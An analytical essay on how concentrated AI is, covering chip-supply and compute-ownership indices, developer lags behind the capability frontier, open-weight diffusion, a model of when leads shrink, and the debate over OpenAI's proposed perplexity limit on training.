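Market boundaries are easier to draw further up the supply chain, because buyers have few substitutes. Akimitsu's concentration indices rise from 1,410 for cloud revenue, through memory and packaging, to 10,000 for extreme-ultraviolet scanners. The three largest cloud companies take 63 percent of revenue, and the largest memory maker has about 57 percent of its market. The memory and packaging shares come from firms that track the industry, not from audited counts, so they're less certain than the index suggests.

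Akimitsu gives no index for chip designers, only an estimate that one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* counts by computing power and gives a lower figure, with Nvidia at 65.5 percent of what five designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100 chips, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Adding the squares of these shares gives an HHI of about 4,800, or an effective number of 2.1 designers.

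A high concentration index identifies a supplier that buyers could not easily replace, but it doesn't show which part is limiting production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each part Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed. In late 2024 and early 2025, they took nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging, and packaging limited how many chips they could make. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and their share fell to between 80 and 85 percent. By the second half of 2025, the four were taking almost the entire supply of memory, and memory had become the limit, even though packaging's index is nearly twice as high. They took only about 11 percent of capacity for the most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that hold the processors, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and computers.

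Memory also differs from gallium, which threatens chip production only through a loss of supply. A memory maker can affect how much compute the world builds by charging more, because memory made up about two thirds of component costs by the end of 2025. A 10 percent rise in its price would therefore raise those costs by nearly 7 percent.

None of these suppliers can easily single out one lab. If TSMC stopped packaging Nvidia's chips, OpenAI would suffer more than Anthropic, because OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips while perhaps half of Anthropic's capacity consists of Amazon's chips, but every other company that buys from Nvidia would suffer too. Suppliers can limit how much compute labs add, but they have little control over chips they have already delivered, which can run for years. An index of supplier concentration should therefore not replace a count of who can train or run a model today.

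### Who can redirect the chips

In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's table of record-size data centres now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Moving 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the end-of-2025 estimates raises the five developers' HHI from about 2,220 to 2,360. A merger that raised it this much would meet the US agencies' test for presuming the merger illegal, but this deal changed who uses the chips without changing who owns them.

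The company that rents compute has the most immediate control over how it is used. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for running its models, and it could shift capacity between the two without buying more chips. It has less control over the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to move such capacity to research, which is a good reason not to count it as the developer's compute when the concern is training.

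An owner takes longer to redirect compute but can redirect more of it. Google could in principle assign all 3.4 million of its running H100-equivalents to DeepMind, giving DeepMind almost twice OpenAI's total. To do so, Google would have to give up cloud revenue, weaken its advertising business and break or wait out contracts, including Anthropic's. The owner's full fleet may be the better measure for someone worried about a seizure of power in an emergency, but the table of users is more realistic for ordinary competition over the next few months.

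Whether a lab owns or rents its chips also matters when it promises to stop training. If a lab that rents keeps its promise and gives up its chips, the owner can rent them to another lab, and only the owner can prevent that.

Governments can give orders to companies on their territory, and sometimes to their own companies abroad. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The HHI by country is therefore at least 5,280, and the effective number at most 1.9. These shares describe where the chips are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that location need not determine who uses a system, because customers can reach many systems remotely, for example through cloud services. Capacity that a Chinese company rents in another country counts toward neither China's share of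 territory nor its share of ownership.

### Total stock, new chips and the largest run

All the figures so far describe a stock of chips at one moment, but some dangers depend on the size of a single training run. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. An H100 has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a developer achieved 30 percent of that speed and trained for 100 days, a run of this size would need about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Each of the five developers had at least six times as many, and the 9.9 million H100-equivalents outside the five could supply up to 98 more holders with 100,000 each. Judging by chips alone, somewhere between 5 and about 100 actors could therefore repeat the run, and an effective number of 4.5 or 31 doesn't narrow that range.

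Growth can raise or lower this count. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. If both trends continued for a year, the stock would have room for 96 runs at the new frontier, compared with 160 at the old one, or for 480 runs of the original size. If a fixed amount of training is enough to produce a dangerous model, fewer developers may be able to train the best model while more become able to train a dangerous one, even before better algorithms reduce the compute needed for either.

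The risk of misuse depends on who has a fixed amount of compute, and many attackers need only enough to run a finished model. A measure of the largest training run would miss these attackers.

When the concern is loss of control, the size of the largest training run is a natural starting point, but it covers only part of a leading developer's research compute. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If AI systems begin to automate that research, the compute available for experiments could matter more than the size of any one run. OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training combined at the end of 2025.

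The leader's gap over the next actor matters most for a seizure of power, and new chips can change it quickly. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the chips at the end of the year had been on the market for less than twelve months. An actor that began such a year with 12 percent of the stock and received no new chips would end it with 4 percent. That gives suppliers, and governments that restrict exports, considerable influence over who leads, but almost none over what the leader does with the chips it already has. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

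The total stock of compute matters again for gradual loss of human influence, but counting chips can understate growth in the work AI does. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Whether that work replaces people depends on who adopts the agents, which chip counts don't measure.

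### The case that two developers will take most of it

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI argues that their share could rise quickly, because OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025 and Anthropic's was probably growing faster. In Epoch's illustration, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

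The calculation is sensitive to small differences in growth. Starting from 18 percent, the pair would pass half of the world's compute in about three and a half years at those growth rates. If their compute grew by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of 4, it would take six and a half years.

More recent figures fit this general trend. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the two companies' chip use grew at those rates while world capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, they would again be projected to pass half of world capacity around the middle of 2029, with Anthropic using about two thirds of their combined share. But spending is an imperfect measure of chip use. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026,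 so some of the extra money bought no extra compute, while newer chips provide more compute per dollar.

The forecast also assumes that customers keep paying for this growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable. The forecast further assumes that Google and Meta leave enough capacity for the two leaders, though Google and Meta have their own frontier labs and could outbid the leaders or keep more chips for themselves. Google's position is especially awkward because it rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it.

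Even if the money and chips are available at first, once the pair use most of the world's compute, their growth has to fall towards the rate at which the industry can build more. World capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Continuing to quadruple compute from that point would require this spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. A slowdown is therefore more plausible, though it could come after the pair have taken most of the available compute.

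If each of them used 40 percent of the world's compute, they would contribute 3,200 points to the HHI for users, compared with about 174 at the end of 2025. The HHI for owners might not change, since they could rent all the chips they used.

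## Who is at the capability frontier, and for how long

xAI used about eight times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5. GPT-5 still scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. Epoch AI puts it at 150 and Grok 4 at 147. The compute figures are speculative and the difference in scores is within the margin of error, but the extra compute clearly didn't buy a large lead. To find out who has the most capable models, one has to compare the models themselves, and then decide how good a model must be to count.

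### Relative and absolute frontiers

A developer is at the relative frontier if its best model can match what the leading model could do a set number of months earlier. It is at the absolute frontier for some capability if its model can do a named thing, such as break into a web browser, whatever the leaders have achieved since. If $p_i(t)$ is the score of developer $i$ at time $t$ and $F(t)$ is the highest score of any developer, the two conditions are

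$$p_i(t) \ge F(t-w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_i(t) \ge \theta,$$

where $w$ is the permitted lag and $\theta$ is the score at which the named thing becomes possible.

The relative bar rises whenever the leader improves, so a developer that stops improving eventually falls below it. The absolute bar is fixed, so the number of developers above it grows unless some close or delete their models. The relative count could stay at four for a decade while the absolute count rose from one to forty.

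The relative count suits concerns about a seizure of power, since that risk depends on how far the leader is ahead of its rivals. The absolute count suits concerns about misuse, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out.

### Developers close to the leader

Epoch AI's scores up to May 2026 allow a fairly complete count as of April 23, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Each lag below is the time since a public model from any developer first reached that score.

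| Developer | Best model | ECI | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 2.5 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | at least 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | at least 5 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8.5 |

Four developers were within three months of the leader and seven were within nine. The lags are less precise than they look. Alibaba's model scored just above GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Z.ai's scored just below it. The difference of a fifth of a point between Alibaba's and Z.ai's scores could account for more than three months of lag, but Epoch AI's margin of error on each score spans about ten points.

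By autumn the order had changed. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top ECI score, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1, which was less than two months old. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on a different index. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot were therefore all at or near the frontier in October, though their order differs between the two indices.

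This closeness didn't last. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174, eight points above Gemini 4 Argon. By early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Closed models are those whose developers don't release the weights, or trained parameters.

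*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures such gaps in days. For each open-weight model, it counts back to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a constant scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed and Kimi's score had not changed. Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

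With a 90-day window, Moonshot was at the relative frontier until the end of November and outside it three days later. Gemini 4 Argon would have dropped out at about the same time if Google had released nothing better. The count for late 2026 is therefore between two and four developers. With a six-month window, Moonshot counts again and so does Amazon, with about six days to spare, which makes the count at least five.

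### How stable the lag is

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart of 324 open models covering a longer period, puts the longest lag at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest at 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The measured lag also depends on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public data and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This is probably partly because developers can train on public questions or tune their models to similar ones. If so, the private benchmarks better indicate how far open models lag on unfamiliar tasks, and the public indices make the frontier look more crowded than it is.

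### Who can do a named dangerous thing

Hacking is the dangerous capability with the best public evidence. When a software maker fixes a security flaw, the fix often becomes visible in the source code before users receive it, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, try this on the Firefox browser. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 apiece, and each attack needed only one click by the victim.

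The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a harder test, in which models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges, and that neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, so an attacker could download a model with similar hacking skill about five months later. Measured by general ability, Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

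The number of developers with dangerous hacking models depends on what the models must be able to do, and these results give a different count for each bar. Z.ai can clear the Firefox bar, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot almost certainly can too. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier, and AISI found large jumps in hacking ability in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in spring 2026. At least two developers have reached Mythos 5's level on the new ranges, and OpenAI is probably a third. For the hardest range, the count from AISI's comparison is zero.

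A developer can also pass an absolute bar while far from the general frontier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. They think similar tools could become important in developing biological weapons. The makers of such tools would not appear in any ranking of general-purpose models.

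### Models the public can't see

All these counts use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI's data list a Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased and give no score for it. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outsiders can't see what goes on inside the company. It offers figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents and how it divides its compute. These would help outsiders judge whether a lab is speeding up, but they don't show how capable its best internal model is.

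Secrecy can make the measured lag between developers too short or too long. Suppose a follower appears to be three months behind the leader. If the leader keeps each model private for three months and the follower releases at once, the true lag is six months. If both wait three months, the public lag is correct. If only the follower waits three months, its model may already equal the leader's. A developer that releases nothing is missing from the count.

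Public counts of frontier labs are better evidence about some catastrophic risks than others. A lab could lose control of a model it never released, and a leading lab planning to seize power would have good reason to hide its lead, so the counts are weak evidence about both risks. They are much better evidence about misuse by outsiders, who can use only the models available to them unless they steal a private one.

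### From one developer to an unknown number of holders

After Moonshot published Kimi's weights, nobody could know how many people might have a copy, although the number of developers who could train such a model stayed the same. Anthropic can close the account of someone who uses Claude to attack a hospital, but Moonshot can't cut off access to a copy of Kimi on someone else's computer. AISI points out that users can remove a released model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model.

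The earlier formula for misuse risk, $1-(1-p)^n$, requires the number of holders $n$, which we can't count after an open-weight release. Download figures don't give $n$, because one person may download a model ten times, one download may serve a whole company, and anyone can pass on a copy. Many people who download a large model also lack the hardware to run it well, though they could rent some. We can only bound $n$ between the number of organisations known to run the model and the number of people who could get both the file and enough computing power.

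Publication also changes who can decisively prevent harm. Until November 4, Moonshot alone could have kept Kimi's weights out of other hands. Afterwards no single actor could, leaving only defensive measures, such as fixing software flaws faster. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as advance notice for this work. In July 2026 it estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and it thinks this has broadly held.

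### Falling costs: more access and a higher top

Even if nobody published weights, dangerous capabilities would spread, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost falls because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations.

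Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of the same improvement. The access effect is that more actors can afford any given level of performance, and the performance effect is that each actor gets more performance for the same money. The leaders therefore move ahead while others reach the leaders' earlier level of performance.

Some hypothetical budgets show the size of the two effects. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut training costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If language models follow the same path and a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today, a company with $10 million can afford it after 1.8 years, and a small group with $100,000 can after 5.4 years. By then, an investor that still spends $100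 million can buy the equivalent of a thousand of the original training runs.

Their model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from the improvements, and that actors have only the models they train themselves. The last assumption fails when weights are open, because someone with no training budget can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first is also false, because the leaders have spent more every year, which widens their lead.

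The value of a lead depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognizing handwritten digits, which programs could do with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s. At such a performance ceiling, the access effect continues but the leaders can't improve further, so the others catch up. In zero-sum contests such as high-speed trading, by contrast, the leader can win nearly everything with a tiny advantage.

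### How a gap in loss opens and closes

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out when a leader's advantage lasts. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer that spends the same amount every year. Each developer's effective compute depends on its investment, hardware, algorithms and data. For both developers, better algorithms and data multiply effective compute by $g_a$ a year, and better hardware multiplies it by $g_h$. Only the frontier developer also multiplies its investment, by $g_i$ a year.

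They start with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. Lower is better. Leaving aside the part that no model can remove, loss falls as a power of effective compute, $L = AC^{-\alpha}$, where $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. If both developers start from $C_0$, the gap after $t$ years is

$$\Delta L(t) = A\left[(g_a g_h)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(g_i g_a g_h)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha}.$$

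The first term is the meek developer's loss and the second is the frontier developer's. Both shrink towards zero, so the gap between them must eventually shrink too.

Suppose loss is $C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is effective compute. Both developers start at $C_0 = 1$, and $C$ grows 10-fold a year for the follower and 40-fold a year for the leader.

| Years | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap in loss | Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Gap in log<sub>10</sub> compute |
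|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.708 | 0.575 | 0.133 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.501 | 0.331 | 0.171 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.063 | 0.115 | 1,024 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.028 | about 1 million | 6.0 |

The gap in loss peaks at 0.172 after about 2.3 years and then narrows, although the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing. Judged by loss alone, the follower appears to have nearly caught up by year ten, when the gap in the logarithm of compute is wider than ever.

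A third way to measure the gap is in time. In any year $t$, the follower has the effective compute that the leader had at $0.62t$, because $10^t = 40^{0.62t}$. The follower is therefore 4.5 months behind after one year and 3.75 years behind after ten. A capability lag can grow without limit even as the difference in loss shrinks toward zero.

Fogelson and colleagues use real growth rates to estimate that a developer with a fixed budget advances at about 55 percent of the frontier's speed. A developer that matched GPT-4 in March 2023 and spent the same amount every year would be about 20 months behind by December 2026. The open-weight figures were three months for Kimi and six for Ergo. The leading open-weight developers must therefore be spending more each year or learning from the leaders' models and publications, and their lag could grow if they lost the means to do so.

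### Bounded and unbounded measures

Loss is one case of a general result. Let $P(C)$ be any measure of performance that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. Fogelson and colleagues call the measure meek if, for all growth factors $b > a > 1$ and any starting point $C_0$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^tC_0) - P(a^tC_0)\right] = 0.$$

Their first theorem is that every measure with an upper bound is meek, meaning that the difference between the two developers' scores goes to zero over time. This is because a score that keeps rising but can't pass a ceiling must approach its lowest possible ceiling, which is the same for both developers. A test with a top mark of 100 percent will therefore show convergence in the long run, whatever its subject.

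Some unbounded measures are meek as well, but only if they grow extraordinarily slowly. The boundary is $\log\log C$, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Taking one logarithm turns the developers' compute into $t\log b + \log C_0$ and $t\log a + \log C_0$. These move apart for ever, but their ratio settles at $\log b/\log a$. A second logarithm turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference, $\log(\log b/\log a)$. In the worked example the difference is 0.47 in every year. An unbounded measure is meek exactly when

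$$\lim_{C\to\infty}\frac{P(C)}{\log\log C} = 0,$$

provided that the slope of $P$ against $\log\log C$ eventually moves in only one direction.

A developer has to square its effective compute to add 0.69 to $\log\log C$. Few unbounded measures in use grow that slowly, so in practice bounded measures converge and unbounded ones usually don't.

But many capabilities have measures of both kinds. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time while another gets it right 99.9 percent of the time. Their accuracy per step differs by less than one percentage point, but the first model can finish a task of about 69 steps half the time, and the second a task of about 693. Task length has no upper bound, so a leader that keeps cutting its errors faster than the follower can keep pulling further ahead on that measure.

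Fogelson and colleagues note that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. Everyone has caught up with the frontier if capability is measured by wins against humans. But chess engines may still improve indefinitely against each other, which matters to anyone whose opponent is an engine.

The same choice arises for catastrophic capabilities. If the danger is that a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a threshold. Anyone whose effective compute keeps growing will eventually cross it, though that can take a long time. In the worked example, the follower crosses a threshold 1.8 years after the leader if the leader crosses it in year three, and three years after if the leader crosses it in year five. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on a rival's compute only delay capabilities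 of this kind.

Other dangerous quantities, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how fast, have no obvious ceiling. A seizure of power depends on rank. The theorems don't cover rank, because a developer's rank depends on the other developers' performance as well as its own. Two models could converge on a bounded test while the better one won every contest between them, so benchmark data showing convergence can't resolve the argument over whether AI at level 30 could dominate AI at level 29.

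Fogelson and colleagues caution that gaps on a bounded measure grow before they shrink, so the next few years could look like permanent concentration. Their model also assumes that better algorithms are available to every lab. If labs keep discoveries secret, followers improve more slowly, but the long-run result still holds as long as some progress is shared. It also holds if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though it takes longer to appear.

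### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using loss, expressed as perplexity, to restrain the whole frontier. Perplexity equals $e$ raised to the loss, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the proposal and included the company's own figures. Developers would adopt common limits, defined partly by perplexity, and would not cross the first until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to some agreed standard. Eight days later, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in a second essay that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September,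 although it lost ground to competitors by doing so.

A lab can measure perplexity after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, before anyone uses the model, so a shared scale would cover the unreleased models that public counts miss. It could also provide early warning of capabilities nobody has thought to test for. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

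That range may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the faster rate, compared with almost three years at the slower one.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's loss curve, but gave three drawbacks of a limit on loss. The most damaging is that such a limit leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for outputs that score well. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. The last column is Anthropic's capability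 index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is well behind o3. If we used loss to decide who was at the frontier, a developer with GPT-4.5 would rank above one with o3.

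Kaplan argues that a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, and that labs could shift the number by changing the training data or the test format. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

There is one estimate of how much progress would escape the limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly if the limit led labs to put all their effort into the later stages.

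Comparing labs is harder still because each measures loss on its own private code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Labs also differ in how they split text into tokens, the fragments that models read. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one lab splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. The second lab would have fallen below a limit of 0.68 with a model no better than the first lab's.

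That problem is fairly easy to fix by using the same text for everyone and dividing the total loss by the text's length in characters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could produce a shared test set without much trouble. They worry more about deliberate cheating. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable it is. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

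Pachocki also admits that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. The same reduction in loss could therefore be a small advance or a very large one. With the exponent of 0.15 from the worked example, reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 2.5 times as much effective compute if the lowest possible loss is 0.30, and about 23 times as much if it is 0.60.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would have outside evaluators work inside the labs. OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier. Larsen and colleagues share most of the objections but still favour a perplexity limit with an independent adjudicator, because a flawed standard would slow progress somewhat and labs could improve it later. Their argument seems right for the overall pace of development, provided the limit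 doesn't displace a better one, but the same number shouldn't be used to rank who is most dangerous.

A limit on loss would also change how many developers are at the frontier. In the worked example, a limit of 0.2 stops the leader after 2.9 years, when the follower's loss is still 0.37. The follower reaches the limit after 4.7 years. If the limit were still in force, two developers could then break it. Whichever did so would take the next step faster because of the discoveries both had saved up in the meantime.

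## Deployed users as a measure

A developer can have far fewer users than the leader even when its models are nearly as capable. In April 2026, Anthropic's best public model was only about two months behind OpenAI's, but in May its assistant, Claude, had less than a quarter as many users as ChatGPT.

A measure of reach can count the people who use an assistant, the organisations that pay for one, the tokens that models process, or the agents running with permission to act, for example by sending e-mail or changing code. A student who asks one question a week adds one person and perhaps a thousand tokens, while a company that sets a hundred agents to rewrite its software adds one organisation and may use billions of tokens.

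### People

OpenAI counts weekly users, while its rivals count monthly ones. A monthly count includes people who open an app once and don't return. If 600 million people use an assistant every day and another 400 million use it on one day a month, the monthly count is a billion. In a typical week, only about 93 million of the occasional users open it, so the weekly count is about 690 million.

The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the companies' own figures with estimates from Sensor Tower, a research firm that applies one method to every app. The table adds a newer figure for Gemini from Alphabet's October results, as reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

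| Assistant | Company's latest figure | Period | Date | Sensor Tower, monthly, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Week | September 2026 | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion | Month | October 2026 | 662 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Month | May 2025 | not given |
| Grok | 117 million | Month | March 2026 | not given |
| Claude | none published | | | 245 million |

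ChatGPT's monthly figure must be at least 1.2 billion, and Gemini's weekly figure is probably well below a billion, so ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is larger than it appears from the companies' numbers. Sensor Tower's estimate for Gemini is also about a quarter below the 900 million Google announced the same month. Among the three apps Sensor Tower measured, the shares are 55, 33 and 12 percent, which gives an HHI of about 4,240 and an effective number of 2.4. That calculation double-counts people who use two assistants and leaves out Meta AI.

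The shares can also move quickly. Rijo cites data from the research firm Comscore on prompts that Americans sent to seven assistants. ChatGPT's share fell from 70 percent in January 2026 to 50 percent in June, while Gemini's rose from 17 percent to 30 percent. The effective number rose from about 1.9 to between 2.6 and 2.9, depending on how the other five assistants divided the rest. Comscore published no margins of error for these shares.

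Which company leads depends on what counts as an assistant. Battelle (2026), in *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*, argues that Google became the largest consumer AI company almost overnight when it built AI Mode, a chatbot, into its search engine, because more than a billion people began using it. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that the number of search-like queries ChatGPT handles is roughly a fifth of Google's query volume. If AI writes the answers to more than a fifth of Google's queries, Google answers more search-like queries with AI than ChatGPT does.

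### Paying customers

More than 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, about one in twelve, pay for it, according to a December 2026 Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI said in February that it had over 9 million paying business users. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to its IPO filing, as summarised by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.

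These two business figures aren't comparable. OpenAI's appears to count individual employees, while Anthropic's counts large accounts, most of them presumably organisations. A bank with 50,000 staff would add 50,000 to OpenAI's figure if it bought ChatGPT for all of them, but only one to Anthropic's if it bought them Claude.

Whether people pay also affects which model they can use. Since October 9, free Gemini accounts have had only Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they used to offer, and consumers need a paid plan to use Gemini 4 Argon. Google doesn't publish subscriber numbers, but most of the app's billion users probably can't use Argon.

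### Tokens, and what OpenRouter misses

Token counts come closer to measuring how much work models do, and they have grown much faster than user counts. Over one year, the Gemini app's monthly users rose by 54 percent, while the tokens Google's models processed through its APIs (the interfaces other software uses to call them) rose more than fourfold to nearly 32 billion a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. A billion people each exchanging 2,000 tokens a day with the Gemini app would account for 2 trillion a day.

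The routing service OpenRouter publishes token counts for competing developers on one scale, and Akimitsu's usage index of 1,149 is based on OpenRouter's figures for July 20, 2026. The largest developer had 19 percent of the tokens, and no other developer reached 16 percent. Chinese developers together had about 66 percent, twice the American share.

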